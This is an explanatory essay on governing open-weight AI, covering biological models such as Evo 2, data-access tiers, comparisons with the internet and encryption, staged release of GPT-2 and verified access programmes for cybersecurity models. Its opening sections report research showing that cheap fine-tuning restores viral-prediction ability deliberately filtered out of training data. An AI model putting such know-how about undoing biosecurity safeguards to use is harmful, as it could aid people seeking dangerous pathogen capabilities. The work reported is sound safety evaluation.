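Developers of biological AI models have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. It learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, as Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They wanted to publish the weights, code and training data without spreading the ability to design viruses that infect people.

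As intended, the omission made Evo 2 poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories, and when the researchers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were close to random. The model performed well on other tasks, such as judging which mutations in a human breast cancer gene cause disease. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round the safeguard.

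Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried this with the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the genomes of 110 viruses that harm people and held back 12 others for testing. One of their measures was perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model's prediction leaves open at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4, and lower scores mean better predictions.

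Fine-tuning lowered the median perplexity on the 110 viruses in the fine-tuning data from 3.84 to 2.16. A model can achieve that partly by memorising, so the 12 unfamiliar viruses are the better test. On those, the median fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. For comparison, Black and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect bacteria, which lowered the median on the unfamiliar viruses to 3.73. The difference between the two fine-tuned models on the unfamiliar viruses was not statistically significant.

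They also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus, which it had never seen, escape antibodies. The score was the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while EVEscape, an existing specialised tool, scored 0.8. Fine-tuning had restored some of the missing ability, but an attacker would have done better with EVEscape on this task.

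In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found a larger recovery. They compared the model's ranking of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 0 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. It took about 29 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs little more than $100 to rent for that long. That correlation is still low, but it is close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses.

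Fine-tuning on related data also partly restored the omitted knowledge. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but held back one species, and the model learned to predict that species in under an hour of chip time. It learned much less about more distant relatives. So withholding the sequences of one dangerous virus achieves little if those of its close relatives are public, but withholding the whole group of related viruses may work better.

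Neither experiment could show how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had included the viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, therefore trained pairs of models from scratch, one with viral proteins and one without, using the design of ESM-2. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, most of all at the largest size, but barely changed it on other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

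Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not an ability to make a dangerous virus, and Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to convert one into the other. Still, a safeguard that costs $80 to undo does little to stop anyone who tries to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them.

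### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data. Several of the researchers who ran the fine-tuning experiments co-wrote it. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels rank data by what an AI model could learn from them, with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
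| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | None required |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Accredited users with physical security keys |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use, in a secure computing environment |
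| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, are more virulent or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening before access, with the tightest security |

The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which link a genetic change to its effect. A sequence alone shows which letters a virus has. Learning that changing one of them helps the virus infect human cells normally takes experiments, which require money and expertise. At levels 3 and 4, approved scientists would send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the output. Researchers in England already study patients' health records this way. This arrangement would also stop anyone from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

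The rules would cover only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most worrying data before they become widely available to AI developers, which is impossible for sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. They want Congress to set up an independent board that would write clear definitions, make decisions by fixed deadlines and allow appeals. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

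Limiting the rules to new data makes them practical but leaves a large gap. Black, Wei, Maiwald and their colleagues all used public data, so the proposal would not have stopped any of their experiments. It would help only if the most dangerous abilities depend on functional data that nobody has yet produced. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will survive and multiply from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if this proved to work in general. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families from the training data mostly affected performance on those families, which suggests that models do not easily infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

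The proposal could also make it easier to publish weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that there is less reason to worry about releasing a model if the data an attacker needs to fine-tune it are controlled.

### Would data controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), admires the proposal but doubts it would cope with a new epidemic. Turner points out that scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks much of this functional research would have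 fallen under level 3 or 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem. They would remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak, and in a companion article in *Science* they suggested that expert panels could make such exceptions. Turner replies that early in an epidemic a decision would be needed before anyone knew how serious it was, and perhaps before the panel had met. Committees are slow, and even a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests.

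The objection is strong for functional data but weaker for the genome. Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine within days of seeing the genome, but the genome would have been at level 1, and quick registration need not have delayed anyone much. At the higher levels, restrictions could lift automatically when a health agency reports an outbreak of a new virus, and the panel could restore them later. This would delay the outbreak response less than waiting for a panel to act, but it would also release sensitive data during some outbreaks that soon died out.

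### Managed access to biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, would also control the models. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels by how far someone could misuse them. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1. Level 2 includes a general model trained on very diverse sequences, but whose predictions nobody has tested in a laboratory. Level 3 might include a model that redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that it escapes existing immunity. Their example for level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on new experiments that test what different variants do.

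A developer would publish the weights, code and training data together only at level 1. To download a level 2 model, a user would need an institutional email address or similar evidence of affiliation. Level 3 would add a check of the user's identity and scientific background, and the user would have to give a reason for using the tool. Level 4 would require a specific project, which the developer could confirm from grant papers or with one of the user's colleagues. Access through an API would need only the checks that apply to downloads one level below, because the developer can watch how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place.

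Under this scheme, Evo 2 would probably have been at level 2 when it came out, so its developers would have had to check who downloaded it. This takes little effort, but it protects the model only while every recipient keeps the file private. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after being released under a similar arrangement. Carter and Butchello propose that licences at levels 3 and 4 forbid any further sharing, and suggest that developers could let approved users work with the weights on protected computers that block export.

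An API can also widen access, since many biologists have neither the chips nor the programming skill to run a model themselves. But someone has to pay for the computers and the staff who check applications. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner writes that universities have only recently begun to reward academics for publishing software and weights. A scientist who releases a model under managed access may get less credit and more work. Carter and Butchello ask funders to pay for hosting, which would address the expense more than the lack of credit.

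They also worry that legitimacy checks will favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, especially in developing countries. A researcher without a well-known employer might have good reasons to study a local outbreak but still fail an automated check, so one interviewee wanted a human to review applications.

### Applying the biological model to weights

Several features of the biological system carry over well to AI weights. Its restrictions are narrow and depend on what an item lets people do. By the same reasoning, a government would restrict only models with particular dangerous abilities, not every large model or every model that knows some biology. Tiers of access also help, because a developer that can choose only between full publication and secrecy will often choose poorly, as the US board nearly did with the H5N1 papers.

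Controlling the physical step also works for AI models when the threat is biological weapons, though not when it is malicious software. DNA suppliers can screen orders from people using open-weight models as easily as anyone else's, so better screening reduces the danger from models that are already public. Screening also burdens legitimate users less than losing access to a model would. Gaps in the American rules leave screening far from complete, but producing and testing a pathogen is difficult even for someone with the DNA.

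The comparison is weakest where it depends on separating dangerous items from harmless ones. A database manager can withhold one record without affecting the others, but a general AI model's weights do not hold facts as separate records, so its developer cannot withhold one fact in the same way.

Harmful data was unusually easy to separate from the rest of Evo 2's training data, because its developers could define what to leave out by the kind of virus and biologists had already labelled the sequences. Even so, others recovered part of the ability this removed for about $100. Language model developers also filter their training data, but they have to find dangerous passages in textbooks, papers and web pages that mix useful and harmful knowledge.

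Developers therefore tend to restrict whole models or versions of them. Carter and Butchello cite EvolutionaryScale, which offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has published a smaller version for academic research. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of it through an online service, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Restricting a model's weights is cruder than withholding a sequence. Barash and Arnon withheld one gene's sequence and published the rest of their findings, but a developer that withholds weights because of one dangerous ability also prevents every other use of the weights.

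## The case for openness, by comparison with the internet and encryption

The engineers who built the internet published its technical rules for anyone to use. After a long dispute, the US government let strong encryption spread too. Advocates of open weights think both decisions turned out well and expect openness to work for AI.

### What the advocates argue

In a speech at the United Nations, Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, compared AI models to the equipment behind websites (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). In the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy a computer from a company such as Sun Microsystems or Hewlett-Packard and run that company's operating system on it. Within a few years, cheap standard computers running open-source software had replaced these machines. LeCun expects the same of AI, because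 customers want systems that cost less and run on their own premises. He also compares restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and considers the dangers "very widely overstated". The history of web equipment is a good reason to expect open models to win customers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are safe.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Large technology companies had once sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system. Linux, a free alternative, was less capable at first but became the standard for cloud computing, because developers could alter it freely and many of them improved it. Zuckerberg expected open models to follow the same path. Customers could fine-tune them, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta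 also had its own reason to favor openness. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and Zuckerberg did not want another company to gain the same power over AI.

On safety, he argued that outsiders could examine open models, and that governments and large companies would hold off malicious users by running the same models on far more computers. Like Andreessen, he thought that keeping models closed would not stop Chinese spies from stealing them.

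Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, puts more weight on how people use a model than on how its developer built it. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he compares a model to a hammer, which nobody can make entirely safe. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but believes openness exposes a technology's problems and so makes it safer.

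Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, fears that relying on a single model would give attackers "one single point of attack". He told Axios, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), that outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and build defences. In the same interview he urged Anthropic to offer everyone Claude Mythos, which the company had limited to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws. But he wanted it offered "as a service", with testing and rapid fixes. This is an argument for wider access to a hosted model, which Anthropic could provide without publishing the weights and could still correct or withdraw.

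Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, defended open weights more cautiously in an April 2026 article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled that similar alarm over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He guessed that running a model like Mythos would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, so many people who could download it would be unable to run it. He also welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models matched closed ones, because it gave people time to study each new ability. But he conceded that cyberattacks might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes morally doubtful. By December the delay was only about three months on Raschka's measure, so Lambert's argument is now less reassuring.

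Many of these advocates have money at stake. Huang told Axios that free AI "should be great for chips", which Nvidia sells. The companies that want restrictions also have a financial interest, because open models compete with their products. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. An argument can be sound even if the people making it profit from it, but a company that publishes weights for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons change. Meta's record shows that this can happen quickly.

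### What Meta did next

A year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might publish less. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, in April 2026 and kept its weights private, but promised open models later.

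In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published another long essay in favour of openness. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In October Meta announced its strongest model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. A few days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model with 816 billion weights, after extra safety training for open release (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who helps lead Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). The licence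 forbids certain uses. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month also need a separate agreement with Meta (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

Open weights currently depend much more than Linux does on a few companies' decisions. Linux has no owner who can withhold a better version, and its licence requires anyone who distributes an altered version to share the altered code. Many companies also contribute improvements to Linux, whereas a single company usually trains a model, and outsiders have no easy way to merge their fine-tuned versions back into it. LeCun wants to change this through Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train one shared model while keeping their data local.

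### How the internet and the web became open

In 1969, the engineers of the ARPANET, the US military research network that grew into the internet, began circulating their technical proposals as "Requests for Comments". In 1974, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for passing data between different kinds of network. Their method developed into TCP/IP, the rules that computers still use to split data into packets and deliver them, and the ARPANET adopted it in January 1983. A university or company could read the rules, write its own software to follow them and join the network without paying for the rules or asking their authors for permission.

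Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, in 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. On 30 April 1993 CERN gave up its rights in the basic web software and let anyone use, copy and alter it. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, was then popular, but the university had just announced that it would charge some users a fee, and many developers turned to the web. Mosaic, an easy-to-use browser that showed pictures alongside text, came out the same year and probably also contributed to the shift.

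The web is strong evidence for letting people build without permission. People could create online shops and Wikipedia without anyone at CERN having to foresee them. The broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori shows that open weights offer a similar freedom.

But the web succeeded partly because its protocols became more useful as more people adopted them, an advantage that model weights lack. A protocol is an agreement about how computers communicate, so a fee that drives some users away makes it worse for everybody. A model can be useful to someone even if nobody else has it, so closing it deprives its potential users of a great deal but does not break a shared network.

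### The dispute over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the count of possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

During the Cold War the US government classed encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want other countries to have encryption it could not break. The police worried about criminals at home, and in 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that unbreakable encryption would let drug traffickers and terrorists plan their crimes beyond the reach of investigators.

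For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the weaker version's encryption in about eight days, using idle computers.

By then, strong encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later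 scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while officials kept copies of the keys for use with a warrant. Hardly anybody bought the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the design that gave officials access.

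In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him it was a munition, and in 1995 he challenged the export rules in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the constitution's protection of free speech covers it. The rules let officials block publication in advance, without a firm deadline or review by a court, and the majority found this unconstitutional.

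The ruling covered only source code that people write and read. The judges did not decide whether the same protection extends to the machine code that a computer runs. Weights seem closer to machine code, since people cannot read ideas in them directly. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then changed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The Bernstein decision is therefore not binding precedent, though its argument has been influential.

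The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. Programmers could publish open-source encryption online if they notified the government. Officials had been under pressure from the court cases and from American companies, which were losing sales. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

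The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* applies this lesson to open weights. The institute, a Washington think tank, asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. This is a good question as long as Chinese companies publish strong models. But a few skilled programmers anywhere could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while few companies can afford to train a leading model. A handful of companies could therefore end the foreign supply of new open models by no longer publishing them, although they could not recall the models already released.

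### What happened after the rules changed

Encryption now protects online shopping, banking and private messages, and the collapse of law enforcement that Freeh feared did not happen. US courts reported that investigators came across encryption in 22 wiretaps in 2000 and could read the messages in every case. Police had more trouble in the 2010s, when popular messaging apps began encrypting everything by default, but they found other methods. In 2020, for example, French and Dutch police announced that they had read millions of messages between criminals by infecting the phones with malware.

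The export rules themselves created a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak keys, because the code for them was still in place. Security agencies also came to rely on strong encryption. When Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies in 2024, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

This record makes the officials' strongest predictions look wrong, but it does not show that the controls were useless. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for years, which may have given the NSA valuable intelligence and time to develop other methods. Crimes that police failed to prevent because they could not read a message rarely appear in statistics. Nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone with stricter controls or with none.

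Encryption was also an unusually favourable case for openness, because it mostly protects the person who uses it. A criminal who encrypts messages becomes harder to catch but gains no ability to read other people's messages. A model that finds software flaws can help its user defend a system or break into one. The encryption precedent therefore supports publishing defensive tools more strongly than it supports publishing a model that is as useful for attack as for defence.

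### Many reviewers and fast repair

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation also signed, argues that open-source software has shown transparency can be more secure than secrecy. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, signed the letter too.

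Part of the argument is that if enough people examine a program, each mistake will be easy for somebody to spot. The programmer Eric Raymond put this in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". There is also an established procedure for repairs, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maintainers. They release a corrected version with a public description of the flaw, and users install the update, often automatically. Other programmers can check that the correction works.

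Open code does not guarantee that anyone reads it. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, contained a flaw for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it in 2014. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords. The project had only one full-time developer. But once the flaw was public, most large websites fixed it within days. Heartbleed supports the claim that flaws in open code are fixed quickly better than the claim that many people review the code.

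Fast repair is the part of the comparison that applies least well to model weights. A website owner wants the corrected version of OpenSSL because the flaw exposes the site to attack, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Meta can publish a safer Muse Spark Open, but an attacker will keep the old file. The companies that signed Nvidia's letter concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

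Weights are also much harder to review than source code. A programmer can read the faulty lines in OpenSSL and see what they do, but a single weight means nothing by itself, so no one can read the 816 billion numbers in Muse Spark Open that way. Researchers instead give the model test questions or study its internal activity while it runs. They find real problems this way, and having the weights helps, but they cannot rule out bad behavior in situations they did not think to test.

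### Repairing the systems under attack

Advocates of openness reply that defenders can repair the software under attack instead of the model. If a model helps attackers find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can fix the flaw, which makes the attackers' copy of the model less useful. Zuckerberg relies on this argument in his August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that one person with an extremely capable hacking AI could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, they would use it to strengthen their own systems.

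In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that people raised the same fears about earlier security tools, such as Metasploit, and that defenders gained more than attackers every time. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made attacks that security staff use to test their own networks. Nobody can take it away from a criminal, but each of its attacks on a known flaw fails on a computer whose owner has fixed that flaw.

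For software, the reply is convincing if defenders can fix flaws quickly enough. Lambert asks how much they can fix during the months when only a few companies have a model like Mythos, and what "will never get fixed". Some hospital equipment and home routers no longer get updates from their manufacturers. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because developing a vaccine against a new virus can take months. For that threat, Zuckerberg would put more effort into controlling harmful materials and speeding up the approval of treatments.

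If safety depends on repairing other systems, it makes sense to give the people who repair them a head start. Zuckerberg similarly wants AI companies to share unfinished models with the government so that engineers can strengthen critical systems before the public gets access, though he opposes long delays. Open-source programmers already do the same when they keep a newly found flaw private until they have a fix. Their example supports a short delay before publishing a model that could help attackers, at least when defenders can use the time.

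### The security and policing that came later

The internet's designers trusted one another and built in little protection against abuse. In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, copied itself to an estimated tenth of the computers then connected and made many of them unusable. In response, the US government funded the first centre for coordinating the handling of such incidents. The internet's standard for sending email, published in 1982, had no way to check who had sent a message, and engineers did not add widely used checks until the 2000s. Even in 2008, a Pakistani telephone company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally blocked it for much of the world for about two hours, because networks used routing information from other networks without verifying it.

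Laws also came late. Countries signed the first international treaty on cybercrime in 2001, and the European Union passed broad rules on how large platforms must handle illegal content only in 2022. In 1996 the US Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, which helped online services grow but left many victims of abuse with nobody to sue.

According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun has answered warnings about AI by saying that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too. Filters now catch most spam, but Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, so "fixed" is too strong. The internet's benefits almost certainly exceed these losses. Even so, its history suggests that people who release an open technology often leave others to pay for making it safe.

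Late repairs to the internet were possible partly because somebody still controlled many of its parts. Email companies could reject messages that failed the new checks, and browser makers could warn users away from insecure websites. Nobody has similar control over an open model that an attacker runs on private machines.

### Where the software comparison breaks down

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that people have wrongly applied the choice between "open" and "closed" from open-source software to AI. An AI system has many parts, including its training data, source code, weights and the computers it runs on, and a developer can open each to a different degree. Opening one part may help with one goal and harm another.

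The legal precedents are also narrower than advocates sometimes suggest. Nobel and colleagues point out that governments tried to restrict particular kinds of code, such as strong encryption and programs that unlock DVDs, but never came close to outlawing open-source software in general. Some proposals for AI would go further. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have given developers of leading models duties they could not meet after publishing the weights.

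A general model has so many uses that a ban on publishing its weights would deprive the public of far more than the encryption rules did. But the encryption dispute does not show that publishing such a model is safe. The officials who lost that dispute misjudged the danger of a single tool, whereas a general model combines many abilities, some of which may deserve more concern than encryption did.

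## How structured and staged access to AI models works

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model and for what. Structured access means letting people use a model under conditions the developer sets and monitors, with the option to withdraw access. Staged release means widening access in steps and checking the risks before each one. Developers often combine the two, hoping to give the public most of a model's benefits before publishing the weights, or without ever publishing them.

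### The access ladder

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access, from models that outsiders may not know exist to models that anyone can download along with their training data. Developers have since added more options in the middle, so seven levels now describe the choices better.

| Rung | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
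| 1. Internal use | Only the developer's staff use the model | Change it or switch it off at will |
| 2. Vetted partners | A few chosen organisations use it, often before launch | Watch each partner closely and end its access |
| 3. Identity-verified users | Approved people make requests that the public version refuses | Trace each request to a known person and suspend the account |
| 4. Monitored public API | Anyone with an account sends requests and builds software on the model | Record and filter requests, ban users, and correct the model for everyone at once |
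| 5. Hosted fine-tuning | Customers alter a copy that stays on the developer's computers | Inspect the training examples, and test or delete the altered copy |
| 6. Weights under licence | Vetted holders run and alter the model on their own machines | Enforce the contract, but not see how holders use the model |
| 7. Public weights | Anyone runs, alters and passes on the model | Publish a better version, which users may ignore |

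The ladder combines two choices: who may use the model and what they may do with it. Solaiman treats these separately, since a developer can offer the same API to everybody or to ten companies. A developer can also give different groups different access, such as a filtered model for the public and a less restricted one for security specialists.

Mistakes are easier to correct on the early rungs. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, because the developer can then update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. By the sixth rung, the developer has to ask every holder to install a correction.

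The model leaves the developer's computers between the fifth and sixth rungs. A licence can require holders to delete their copies, but the developer cannot reliably check that they did. Publishing the weights is the only step a developer cannot undo, though a leak from a licensed holder has the same result.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It had 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 1,900 times as many. On 14 February, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and let researchers try a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the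 model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers called this a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI published the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in February 2019. In May it adopted a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four research institutions studied the model during the staged release. Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used the larger versions through a secure interface, or did both.

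Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge articles that GPT-2 had written with some human selection. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, as OpenAI reported in August. A later survey scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The full model's text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to catch 99.9% or more.

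The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 produced useful research but did little to keep the technology from others. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November, other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its plan mainly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

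OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused. Its staff had watched public forums, where people discussed misusing the model but showed little ability to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, so its release is weak evidence about what staging would achieve with a dangerous model. Staged release also depends on smaller versions showing what larger ones can do, so it would fail if a dangerous ability appeared only in the largest version.

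### Using a model without holding it

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published, so OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the release. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a different approach in *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as an example of this approach, because OpenAI could not stop people from modifying the published versions, and the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

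Shevlane starts from the fact that model weights are both information and a tool. A developer that can only share or withhold information cannot give people exactly enough for good uses. Microsoft researchers, for instance, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all. Hosting a model lets people use the tool without getting the information they would need to copy it.

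Structured access requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, or apply them through procedures such as vetting, quotas and bans. A company that did not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at harmless medical tasks. It could instead turn away customers who planned to offer diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these rules by altering the model or building their own version.

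OpenAI's GPT-3 was Shevlane's main early example. The company offered the model through an API in 2020, allowed uses it considered generally safe, such as picking out keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane also wanted hosted models to provide some of the benefits of openness. For example, outside researchers could send the developer a program for studying the model's internal activity, and the developer could run it and return the results.

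### Who qualifies for verified access

In 2026 the third rung developed fastest in cybersecurity. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Security professionals can apply to one of three tiers with less restrictive filters. All three include Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Claude Mythos. In exchange, users accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

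OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could show that they worked in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check and log in with a physical security key, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account with a stolen password. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

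Organisations go through a separate process. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned defensive work. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Identity checks are useful mainly because they make it hard for a banned user to return under another name and give investigators somebody to look for. They cannot reveal what a user intends to do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for businesses and security specialists, that the checks will not prevent all misuse, and it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

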